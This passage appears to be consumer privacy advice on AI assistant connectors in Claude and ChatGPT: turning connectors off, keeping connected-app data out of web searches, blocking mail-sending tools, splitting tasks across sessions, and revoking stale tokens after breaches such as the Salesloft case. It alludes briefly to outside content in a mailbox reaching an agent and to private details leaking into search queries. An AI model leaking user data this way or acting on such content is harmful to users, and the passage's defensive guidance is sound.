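Claude's users can switch a connector off for one conversation. This is harder in ChatGPT, which can call a connected app even if the user hasn't added it to the chat. ChatGPT may also use information from connected apps when it writes web searches, so private details could end up in a query. Disconnecting the account before open-ended web research is a more reliable way to keep its data out of searches.

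A mailbox is harder to separate from outside content, but users can at least block the tools for sending mail and avoid opening other private accounts in the same session. Splitting a task like the invoice errand into two sessions gives more protection but takes longer, so it is probably worth doing only when the accounts hold something whose loss would do serious harm.

Old connections are worth removing even if the agent never uses them, because their tools can change and thieves can use any token that still works, as they did in the Salesloft case. No study has tested how often people should review their connections, but the end of a project or subscription is a good time. Duplicate connections are also worth looking for.

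To remove access, the user has to disconnect the account itself. Anthropic notes that users can also revoke Claude's access in the other service's settings. Doing both is sensible, especially after a breach at the AI company or the connector's developer. In ChatGPT, disconnecting one account may leave other linked accounts active, and users must separately delete old chats, saved files and memories that contain information from the app.
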